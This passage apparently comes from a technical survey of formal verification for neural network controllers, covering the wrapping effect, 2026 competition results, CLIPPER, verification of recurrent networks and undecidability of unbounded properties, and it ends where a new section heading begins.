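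The error is easiest to measure for a set that rotates. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses Moore's classical example of a square 0.1 wide that circles the origin without changing size. If a program turns the square by 45 degrees and encloses the result in an upright box, the box is √2 times as wide as the square. The program then turns this box, so the next enclosure is wider by another factor of √2. After eight turns, the square is back where it started and still 0.1 wide, but the computed box is 1.6 wide and has 256 times the area.

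This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it can occur even when the true set shrinks. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) analyses systems in which each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A. The long-run size of the true set depends on ρ(A), the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. The size of the computed boxes depends on ρ(|A|), where |A| is A with all minus signs removed. If each step turns the square by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, ρ(A) is 0.9 but ρ(|A|) is about 1.27. After eight steps, the true width is 0.043 and the computed width is 0.69.

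One remedy is to use shapes that can turn with the set. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) develops another, which is to divide the set into smaller parts, analyse each separately and take the union of the results. The bounds are much tighter on a small part, but the number of parts multiplies with every dimension. Halving the range of each of 12 variables gives 4,096 parts.

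Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured the wrapping effect for a small rover near an obstacle. They computed the set of states from which a collision is possible within a time limit, once with NNV, a 2025 competition entrant, and once with a method that solves an equation for the worst possible future on a grid of states. NNV enclosed its sets in boxes at every step and produced a set 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a limit of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The grid method avoids wrapping but works only for systems with few variables. With 100 points per dimension, the rover's three variables need a million grid points, and a quadrotor's 12 would need 10²⁴.

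### Proofs and failures in 2026

CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a symmetric shape built by adding line segments, and it can be rotated without wrapping error. Polynomial zonotopes can also represent curved sets.

CORA attempted 15 tasks in 2026, not counting VerticalCAS. Some benchmarks account for more than one task because they have more than one controller. CORA proved 11 of the properties, one of them only for a reduced starting set, refuted two and left two undecided. The table shows how many seconds each program needed for a proof on some of the tasks. A dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

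| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67 | 825 | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | not verified | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |

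The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. It must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004. That range is a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, so the proof covers a trillionth of the original starting set's volume.

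In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must stay within a speed limit of 0.2 + 0.002054d metres per second for 40 seconds, where d is the distance between them in metres. CORA stopped without a proof after 95 seconds because the computed set explodes over time, although simulated runs look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, but the starting set also leaves very little margin. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and can be moving at 0.396 m/s when the limit is 0.403 m/s, so any over-approximation has less than 2% to spare at the outset. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved, which reduces the top starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

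The cart-pole controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. From 8 to 10 seconds after the start, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its size in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. No other program reported a proof. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of the control steps makes the proof difficult, since each step can loosen the bounds a little.

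The programs also found controllers that fail. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all refuted the airplane property, and JuliaReach's counterexample leaves the permitted region within seven decisions. The set of solved tasks barely changed from 2025. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Making a controller easier to verify

The two navigation controllers each have two hidden layers of 64 units and must steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal in 6 seconds. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and CORA had to divide the starting set repeatedly to verify it, which took 412 seconds. The other was trained with a form of reinforcement learning that aims at robustness, and CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds.

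Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights using individual states. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced training on whole sets of possible inputs, with the weights adjusted according to the network's outputs for the entire set. A controller trained this way should react similarly to neighbouring states, keeping the range of possible commands narrow and slowing the growth of the reachable set. In the experiments, training against deliberately chosen bad inputs helped only against the method used to choose them, while set-based training also made the networks easier to verify.

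CORA's developers helped to devise this training method, but it also helps other programs. CROWN-Reach verified the robust controller six times as fast as the standard one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. However, this comparison covers only one pair of controllers on one task.

In the double-pendulum benchmark, three programs showed that the controller labelled "more robust" violates its property. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the less robust controller satisfies its own property, but that property allows a wider range of states.

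Another approach is to repair a controller after verification has failed. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and issue one fixed command in each. When the computed set reaches a state from which the current command is unsafe, their program looks for a safer command. If none exists, it tries to intervene a step earlier, because a car already too close to an obstacle may be unable to stop.

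In one driving task, all 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller were safe, but verification failed. The program then changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and verification succeeded. Kresse and colleagues point out that the changed cells may have contained rare failures that the simulations missed, or may have been harmless and looked dangerous only because the bounds were loose. They also certified three repaired controllers of their own for the docking task. The competition's docking network is of a different type and remains unverified.

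### CLIPPER: analysing the whole run at once

The programs described so far pass a set from one step to the next. Others write all the steps as one large optimisation problem, which preserves the relations between steps but becomes slow for larger networks. Existing programs of this second kind accept only ReLU controllers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine the two approaches in a program called CLIPPER.

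CLIPPER builds one computation graph for the entire run. The graph contains a copy of the network and the equations of motion for every time step, and each step's output state is the next step's input. The program encloses each nonlinear function in the equations between two flat surfaces, much as it encloses a ReLU unit between two lines. It can then pass linear bounds through the equations and the network together.

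By default, CLIPPER uses concrete reachability, Akinwande and colleagues' term for computing a box for each time step and starting the next step from that box. This is fast but discards the relations between variables and between steps. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, CLIPPER switches to symbolic reachability, which keeps the bounds on later states as linear formulas in the starting state and inserts numbers only at the end. In Moore's example, concrete reachability would give a width of 1.6 after eight turns, while symbolic reachability would give the correct width of 0.1 because it would first combine the eight rotations, which cancel out. When the physics is nonlinear, the formulas are approximate, and CLIPPER still needs the concrete boxes to determine the range over which each formula must hold.

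If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem into cases. Open-loop verifiers usually split the set of inputs, or split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off. CLIPPER can also split the range of a state in the middle of a run, for example by whether a vehicle's heading at step 15 is above or below some angle. The bounds on the later physics then have to hold over a smaller range. In a test on two benchmarks, splitting intermediate states as well as inputs gave a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting inputs alone with the same number of cases, and took 15–25% longer.

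CLIPPER never split a neuron in the competition's benchmarks. In the unicycle's network of 500 units, only seven could be either on or off at the start of the analysis, so most of the looseness in the bounds came from the unicycle's dynamics.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition, after converting the physics to discrete time steps. By their count, eight of the properties hold in this version. CLIPPER certified six of them and CORA five, with these times in seconds:

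| Task | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| TORA (cart on a spring), first controller | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 3.5 | undecided |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | undecided | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | undecided |

CLIPPER was much faster than the older programs that treat the whole run as an optimisation problem. The two that Akinwande and colleagues tried took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the unicycle. However, CORA produced the tightest final set on six of the 12 tasks, compared with two for CLIPPER, and was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation tasks. In these tasks the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, which fit a rotated set loosely (the wrapping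 effect), so it has to split more often.

Akinwande and colleagues think CORA failed on attitude control because its method needs more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. The competition results do not fit this explanation well, because there CORA verified the same attitude controller in 5 seconds and the larger quadrotor system in 33, with the physics modelled in continuous time. The conversion to discrete time or the choice of settings may have mattered more. For cruise control, the researchers had to change one of CORA's usual settings because it caused a crash, and CORA then took 60 seconds, compared with 3 in the competition.

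### One network, several models

Using a different version of a model's equations can reverse a verification result. Akinwande and colleagues converted continuous physics to discrete steps with Euler's formula, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt, as the competition's organisers recommend. The formula holds the rate of change at its starting value throughout each step.

This changes the outcome on the TORA benchmark, in which a controller influences a cart on a spring by turning a weight inside the cart. In continuous time, all four programs in the 2026 competition proved that two of the controllers bring the cart to its target within 5 seconds. In the discrete version, both controllers miss the target. Euler's formula can explain the failure without any fault in the networks. A cart on a frictionless spring swings with constant amplitude, but the formula multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + Δt²) at every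 step. For steps of half a second the factor is 1.118, so the amplitude triples over ten steps, and the weight's influence is too small to prevent this.

The same calculation casts doubt on the certificate in the table above for the first TORA controller. Akinwande and colleagues list a time step of one second and require the cart to stay within 2 units of the centre for 20 steps. With that time step, Euler's formula puts the cart more than 2.3 units from the centre at the third step from every permitted starting state, whatever the controller does. Either the certificate is wrong or it applies to a model with a different time step.

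Results also depend on how often a program assumes the controller acts. Most programs assume sampled control, in which the network reads the state at intervals and holds its command in between, but immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, found that this difference led to opposite results on two benchmarks, the single pendulum and attitude control. immrax found violations in both, while the other programs that solved them proved the properties. For attitude control in 2026, the table in the report by Sasaki and colleagues lists a violation found by immrax, but the text describes a successful proof.

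The single pendulum's controller must bring the pendulum to within 1 radian of upright after half a second and keep it there for another half second. The network does this when the physics is continuous and the control is sampled. The same network fails when the control is also continuous, because a run from one corner of the starting set arrives too late. It also fails when the control is sampled and the physics is computed with Euler's method.

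Sampled control with continuous physics is closest to how digital controllers work, but the competition's models are still far from real machines. The airplane model sets both mass and gravity to 1, and its controller sets the total force on the airplane directly, so the model needs no aerodynamics. The only disturbance in the unicycle model is an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. Proofs about these models therefore do not cover effects such as wind gusts or tyre wear.

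### Controllers that must estimate the state

The competition's controllers also receive the exact state, whereas a real vehicle has to estimate its position from cameras and other sensors. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that most of the verification literature makes the same assumption. The paper replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that turns a state and some random numbers into an image. The image generator and the controller together form one larger controller that takes the state as its input, so the usual methods apply. The proof then also depends on whether the generator can produce every image the real camera might record.

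Akinwande and colleagues tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system of this kind. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 of those follow from a simple stopping-distance calculation that assumes the car never brakes and only drag slows it. Analysing the network added just 11 cells, in experiments that took 120 hours of GPU time.

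Lin and colleagues assume only that the estimated state differs from the true state by a bounded amount, so they don't need to model images. They let the error take its worst possible value at every moment. In one case study, an aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline. Lin and colleagues based the error bounds on the network's errors on simulated images, and proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of those errors. With slightly wider bounds, the aircraft could leave the runway under the original controller, but it remained safe under other settings of the controller's two parameters.

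The remaining 0.32% could matter over a whole run. If the camera supplied ten images a second and the errors were independent, about 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. The proof would not apply to those runs, although a single large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway. The bounds come from simulated images, and errors on a real runway could be larger.

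In Lin and colleagues' second case study, a lunar rover navigates in the dark, and its position error can grow by 0.1 m every second until it switches on its headlights. They calculated how long the rover can safely drive before it needs the lights. They also tested one controller with 10,000 random simulations from each point on a grid of starting states. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found, because random errors rarely combine in the most damaging way.

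Part of this analysis can also run while the system is operating. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses a neural network verifier to compute all the states consistent with the current observation, given a limit on how far noise or an attacker could have altered it. A safety filter then adjusts the controller's command to keep the system safe in all of those states.

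## A recurrent network checked over a fixed number of steps

The competition's controllers have no memory, so they always respond to the same state with the same command. The aircraft advisory systems carry over only the previous advisory, so a verifier can treat each possible advisory as a separate case. A recurrent neural network carries over a list of real numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it at every step. The list can take infinitely many values, so a verifier cannot check them one at a time.

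Engineers use recurrent networks when a single observation does not fully describe the situation. In one version of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the controller receives the lander's position, its angle and whether each leg is touching the ground, but not its speed. It has to estimate the speed from successive observations, which requires memory.

### Tracking the memory along with the world

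In the simplest kind of recurrent network, the hidden state at step t is

hₜ = ReLU(Wₓoₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b),

where oₜ is the current observation and training has fixed the weights Wₓ, Wₕ and b. The network computes its action from hₜ, and the hidden state usually starts at zero.

A verifier must therefore track pairs (x, h) of a physical state and a hidden state, and each pair may have several successors if, for example, the wind can vary. The Lunar Lander network described below has two recurrent layers of 32 units each, so its hidden state adds 64 numbers to the handful that describe the lander.

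One shortcut is to let the hidden state take any value in a box and check whether the network could ever choose a bad action. If it could not, the network is safe. If it could, the network may still be safe, because most hidden states in the box may be impossible, meaning that no sequence of observations produces them. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) measures the difference for networks that steer an agent around obstacles on a 4×4 grid. The networks chose an action leading to a collision in 23.87% of cases when hidden states were sampled from the whole box, but in only 1.44% of cases among hidden states that could occur.

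The paper's method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the second figure. It records the hidden states that occur during training, trains a classifier to recognise possible ones, and tests the network on a random sample of those. On the 4×4 grid it gave 1.42% in 0.03 seconds, with a stated error of at most one percentage point at 99% confidence. The exact calculation took 223 seconds, and on a 16×16 grid with 12 memory units it exceeded its 45-minute limit. RNN-ProVe does not prove that a network is safe, and it relies on training to have covered the hidden states that will occur in use. It measures the share of possible hidden states that lead to a bad action, which can differ from the share of runs because a rare hidden state counts as much as a common one.

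### Unrolling the network

To prove a property over a fixed number of steps, one can replace the recurrent network with a longer, "unrolled" network that has no loop. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) does this in a program called RNSVerify. To compute the third action, for example, the unrolled network takes the first three observations as input and updates the hidden state in three successive layers. The paper proves that the unrolled network gives the same output as the recurrent one.

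RNSVerify then turns the unrolled networks and the equations of the environment into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit y = ReLU(z), whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, needs one variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints describe the unit exactly. The program adds the requirement that the run violates the property and passes all the constraints to a standard solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds.

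Akintunde and colleagues tested this on a network with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. In one test, the pendulum had to be no more than π/70 radians (about 0.045) to the left of vertical after three steps. RNSVerify found a run that breaks this limit. The pendulum starts upright and motionless, the network pushes it the same way three times, and it ends up 0.046 radians to the left.

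RNSVerify's running time depends heavily on how the observations enter the unrolled network. It can multiply them all by the weights Wₓ at the start, or pass each one through the layers unchanged until it is needed. The first option turns each short observation into 16 numbers, all of which RNSVerify has to carry through the layers. From the fourth step onwards, the second option was faster in every test. At step 8 it took 0.7 seconds, while the first took between 240 and 693 seconds.

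Both options repeat a lot of work because the program builds a new unrolled network for every action. The network for the fourth action, for example, recalculates the hidden states already in the network for the third. Eight actions require networks of length 1 to 8, which together contain 36 copies of the recurrent layer. The pendulum problem grew from 273 variables at step 1 to 4,970 at step 8 with the better option and 11,130 with the other. The published counts for both options grow as a cubic function of the number of steps.

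### Bound propagation through time

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) combines two methods that avoid unrolling. The faster one, bound propagation through time, works like the forward reachability methods in the competition, but the set it computes also includes the hidden state. The set is a box at each step, and if the last box does not satisfy the property, the result is "unknown".

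They illustrate its weakness with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t−1)), with z(0) = 0.

The number z is both the network's output and its memory, and the inputs may change at every step. Suppose we want to verify that z is at most 2 after three steps.

Given the input ranges, y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. Therefore y₁ − y₂ is at most 1, so z ≤ 1 after the first step. At the second step, the memory may already be 1 and the network may add another 1, so the upper bound rises to 2. At the third step, it rises to 3. Bound propagation therefore proves that z is at most 2 after two steps, but does not determine whether this still holds after three.

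The calculation is too pessimistic because it combines the largest y₁ with the smallest y₂. These cannot occur together, since y₁ can equal 1 only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is also 1. Without memory, the error would stay small because the limit on z would be 1 at every step, but the memory adds the errors from successive steps together.

Tighter bounds slow this growth but do not stop it. The unit y₁ has an input between −1 and 1, so its output lies below the line ½(−x₁ + x₂ + 1). Using this line and keeping y₂ as x₁ + x₂ reduces the largest possible increase from 1 to ½ per step:

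| After step | Limit on z from ranges alone | Limit on z with the line | True value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The line is enough to settle the question at step 3, but the same question is open again at step 5.

The same accumulation affects open-loop checks of whether small changes to a sequence of inputs can change the label a recurrent classifier gives it. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) reduce this accumulation by splitting the range of a unit's input at zero, so that the ReLU is exactly linear on each part. Splitting every unit at every time step would create too many combinations, so their program ranks the hidden states by their contribution to the property and splits only at the most important time steps. On image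 and pen-stroke benchmarks, this verified more cases than bounds alone but took more computing time.

### The recursive encoding and adaptive splitting

The second method used by Hosseini and colleagues is exact and also produces a mixed-integer program. It comes from *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023). It makes the hidden state at each step a variable of the program, instead of recalculating it from all earlier observations. For example, the constraints for step 3 refer directly to the hidden state at step 2, whose own constraints are already in the program. Each further step adds the same number of variables, so the program grows in proportion to the number of steps.

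The toy network's encoding has three ReLU units per step, so three steps need nine 0-or-1 variables, with up to 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Adaptive splitting reduces this number by running bound propagation first. The bounds show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second unit is always on and y₂ = x₁ + x₂. This removes one variable per step and leaves at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

The toy network is small enough to verify by hand. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁. If x₂ < x₁, then y₁ = 0, so y₁ − y₂ = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither value can be positive, so the network never adds anything to the memory. Since z starts at 0, it stays at 0 for any inputs, and the limit of 2 holds at step 3 and every later step.

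Bounds that are too loose to prove a property can therefore still speed up an exact proof. In the toy network, the limit of 3 on z did not prove the property, but calculating it showed which unit was always on.

### Ten steps of Lunar Lander

Hosseini and colleagues compared three methods on the Lunar Lander network: unrolling, the recursive encoding alone, and their full method, which combines the recursive encoding with bound propagation and adaptive splitting. The network can fire one of three engines or do nothing, and the wind is uncertain. They checked whether the lander's angle is within a given limit of upright after exactly t steps. The table shows the times in seconds for the tightest limit, π/30 radians (6 degrees), with a timeout of 10,000 seconds.

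| Step | Unrolling | Recursive encoding | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,729 | 49 | 33 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 8 | timeout | 336 | 193 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392 | 396 |

Most of the improvement over unrolling comes from the recursive encoding, which alone was 111 times as fast as unrolling at step 5. For the three angle limits that Hosseini and colleagues tested, adding bounds made the method 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as the recursive encoding alone at steps 4 to 9, and about four times as fast at step 10. They describe this further gain as around an order of magnitude at later steps, which is more than their table shows.

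The gains are much larger at the start, where bound propagation alone settles the question. It did so for the first three steps with the 6-degree limit and the first two with the 9- and 18-degree limits. This is odd, because a box of angles that lies within 6 degrees also lies within 9. One possible explanation is that every angle in the box at step 3 exceeded 6 degrees, which would refute the tightest limit and leave the others undecided.

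Each entry in the table covers the angle at a single step. To show that the lander stays within the limit throughout the first ten steps, the combined method would have to check all ten, which would take about 18 minutes in total. The standard version of Lunar Lander runs at 50 steps a second, so ten steps cover a fifth of a second of flight. The combined method's time grew by a factor of about 1.5 per step between steps 4 and 10. At that rate, it would reach the timeout at about step 18.

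The results also depend on a simplified environment. The encoding accepts only piecewise-linear equations, but the lander's motion involves sines and cosines. Hosseini and colleagues replaced these with piecewise-linear approximations, so the method is exact only for the approximate lander. The competition's discrete-time benchmarks showed that a change in the equations can reverse a result.

### Decidable but expensive

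When the equations and the network are both piecewise linear, an algorithm can decide every property that covers a fixed number of steps. A run of t steps involves finitely many ReLU units and finitely many other points where the equations switch between linear pieces. Once the algorithm has chosen a piece for each of them, linear equations and inequalities describe the whole run, and linear programming can determine whether any such run violates the property. There are finitely many combinations, so the algorithm can check them all. This argument fails when there is no last step, and Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem is then undecidable in general.

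A property that combines several steps can't always be verified by checking each step separately. For example, a pendulum may be required to be upright at step 3 or at step 4. If some runs are upright only at step 3 and others only at step 4, both separate checks fail even though the property holds. The algorithm must instead search for a single run in which the pendulum is upright at neither step. It can do this with the recursive encoding, which contains the variables for all the steps.

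The algorithm is guaranteed to finish, but it may take a very long time because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as it does for networks without memory. The Lunar Lander network needs one 0-or-1 variable per step for each recurrent unit, so the maximum number of combinations rises by a factor of 2⁶⁴ at every step, although the measured times grew by a factor of only about 1.5.

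A similar pattern holds for state space models, a newer type of network with memory, used in some language models. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study whether any input sequence can make such a model accept. The question is undecidable in general. If the sequence length is limited, the difficulty depends on how the limit is written. The problem is NP-complete, like solving mixed-integer programs, if a limit of 1,000 steps is written as 1,000 symbols, and PSPACE-hard if it is written in binary, which takes only ten digits. The question is also decidable without a length limit if the model's numbers have limited precision, because the memory then has only finitely many possible values.

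One way to reduce the computation is to calculate exactly only where approximation could add the most error. Zhang and Xu's *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents the reachable set as a hybrid zonotope, a zonotope with extra two-way choices that let it describe many separate pieces at once. Each ReLU unit that could be on or off adds one choice, so an exact set becomes more complicated with every step. The user can limit the number of choices. The program then ranks the undecided units from all steps by how much error approximating them could introduce, treats the highest-ranked ones exactly and approximates the rest.

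The measure of error is the area of the triangle that encloses the unit's graph. For an input between −1 and 3 the area is 1.5, and for an input between −0.1 and 3 it is 0.15, so the program would treat the first unit exactly before the second. In an example with ten hidden units, raising the maximum gave a smaller set at step 5. With enough choices the set is exact, but only for the modelled physics, because this work also uses a recurrent network to model the physical system.

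### Two and four agents

When several agents with memory act in the same environment, the verifier has to track all their hidden states together. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on Simple Spread, a task in which agents move around a plane and try to occupy landmarks without colliding. Each agent's network has two recurrent layers of eight units, so two agents have 32 hidden-state values in total and four agents have 64. The agents can start anywhere in a square.

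The researchers checked two properties of the first agent. One requires it to reach a landmark within t steps and then stay there for t steps. The other requires that, from each of the first t steps, it reach a landmark within t steps. They tested values of t up to 9, so the properties can depend on events up to 18 steps ahead. Verification time grew almost exponentially with t for both two and four agents.

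The paper reports that the first property holds and the second fails, which is impossible because the first implies the second. The formulas were probably swapped, since the paper describes the properties in words in the opposite order. If so, the agents keep returning to landmarks without staying at them. This does not affect the finding about growth in time.

Marzari and Marchesini avoid the combined memory by checking each agent separately and reporting the worst result. In their task, two agents must both push when they stand in front of a box. Using RNN-ProVe, they estimated that the worse agent would fail to push for 1.2% of its possible hidden states on a 10×10 grid and 1.7% on a 20×20 grid. Each estimate took less than a tenth of a second. The stated error margins, 1.8 and 2.1 percentage points, are larger than the estimates, so the true figures could be zero or more than twice as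 high. Separate checks work only because this property concerns one decision by each agent. A proof about whether two agents collide several steps later would still have to follow them together, because the outcome depends on both of their memories and on how their actions interact.

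## Cart-pole and pendulum controllers checked without a time limit

A requirement such as "the pole never falls over" applies to every future step, so checking a fixed number of steps cannot prove it. Verifying unbounded LTL properties of neural agents with memory is undecidable in general, but verification programs can still settle many individual cases. Hosseini and colleagues attempted such verification for recurrent networks that balance a pole on a cart or swing a pendulum upright.

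### Why no algorithm settles every case

The proof of undecidability relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program. If recurrent networks can imitate every program, predicting what a network will eventually do is at least as hard.

A hidden state of fixed length can store any amount of information if its numbers can have unlimited digits. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) describe a unit that stores everything it reads. For an alphabet of nine symbols, the update is hₜ = 10hₜ₋₁ + c, where c is the number of the new symbol. After reading symbols 3, 1 and 4, the unit holds 314. They build on a 1995 result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag to show that for any program there is a recurrent ReLU network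 that imitates it and produces a signal that is 1 at the step when the program stops and 0 at every other step.

Hosseini and colleagues place such a network in an environment that returns the network's last action as the next state. The property "eventually the signal exceeds ½" then holds exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could check this property for every network would solve the halting problem.

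The problem also affects controllers without memory, because the environment can store the information for them. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows this with a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose halting problem is also undecidable. Its program has numbered lines, and each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The machine's state is therefore three numbers, the current line and the values of the two counters. A ReLU network with six hidden layers can calculate the next three numbers from the current ones, and the environment only has to pass them back to the network.

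Hosseini and colleagues point out that an earlier proof for memoryless agents is flawed, because it uses ReLU units to build a function with a jump, and ReLU units can produce only continuous functions. The counter machine avoids this problem by using only whole numbers. For example, ReLU(n − k + 1) − 2ReLU(n − k) + ReLU(n − k − 1) is continuous, but for whole numbers it is 1 if n = k and 0 otherwise. The network can use it to tell which line of the program comes next.

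Schilling and Zimmermann also show that, for a class of environments that includes those switching between linear rules, a program can compute the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. This search eventually finds a bad state if one is reachable, but it may run forever if none is.

These proofs rely on numbers of unlimited size or precision, which no real computer has. Limited precision makes the question decidable in principle, as it does for state space models. However, the 64 hidden values of the Lunar Lander network, stored in 32 bits each, have 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible combinations, which is too many to check one by one.

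### What finite evidence can settle

A single finite run that reaches a bad state refutes "always". Checking a fixed number of steps can prove "eventually" if every run reaches the goal within that number. To refute "eventually", one can look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal. To prove "always", one can look for an inductive invariant.

Hosseini and colleagues list what each kind of evidence can show about four kinds of formula. The last, "p release q", requires q to hold up to and including the first moment when p holds, or forever if p never does.

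| Evidence | always q | eventually q | p until q | p release q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | refute | prove | prove or refute | prove or refute |
| Lasso | – | refute | refute | refute |
| Inductive invariant | prove | refute | refute | prove |

Each entry means that the method works for some formulas of that kind. For instance, an invariant refutes "eventually q" if it contains no state where q holds, because then no run reaches such a state.

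The argument for the lasso entry under "release" has a gap, because it combines a run on which p never holds with a violation of q that may occur on a different run. For example, on one run p may never hold while q always does, and on another p and q may both hold at the start and q fail later. Both runs satisfy "p release q". The gap matters little in practice, because every violation of a release formula appears after finitely many steps, so a bounded check can find it.

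There are true properties that no method in the table can prove. Suppose a number x starts anywhere above 0 and up to 1, and doubles at every step. Every run eventually reaches or passes 1, but for any given deadline, a run that starts close enough to 0 will miss it. Checking a fixed number of steps therefore can't prove that every run gets there.

### Lassos and a gap in the search

For an agent with memory, a lasso must return to the same physical state and the same hidden state. These two states determine what can happen next, so the agent and its environment can repeat the loop forever without reaching the goal. If the environment is uncertain, for example because of wind, the run has the same wind on each pass through the loop.

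The published pseudocode searches for lassos by computing sets. It starts with every possible initial pair of physical and hidden state outside the goal. At each step, it computes the possible successors and removes those in the goal. If the resulting set overlaps with one from an earlier step, it reports a lasso and marks "eventually" as false.

However, two sets can overlap without any single run repeating a state. Suppose runs can start at a or b, a leads to b, and b leads to the goal. The set of states is {a, b} at the start and {b} after one step. Both sets contain b because one run starts there and another arrives a step later, so the pseudocode reports a lasso even though every run reaches the goal within two steps.

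This can also happen with continuous states. If a vehicle starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and moves ½ to the right at each step, it reaches 2 within four steps. But its possible positions at the start and after one step overlap between ½ and 1, so the pseudocode would report that it may never reach 2. False overlaps are less likely with a recurrent controller because the hidden states must match too.

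The paper's definition of a lasso requires a single run, but the proof contains the same mistake as the pseudocode. The mistake is easy to correct because the recursive encoding already has variables for the physical and hidden states at every step. The program can therefore have the solver search for a single run whose state at step t equals its state at an earlier step. Neither the conference paper nor the longer version states whether the researchers' program does this.

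Even a correct lasso search misses some failures. A vehicle that halves its distance to a target at every step never arrives and never repeats a position, so the search finds no loop. An invariant can prove that the vehicle never arrives, because the set of positive distances contains the start, no step leaves that set, and the target is outside it.

### Searching for an invariant

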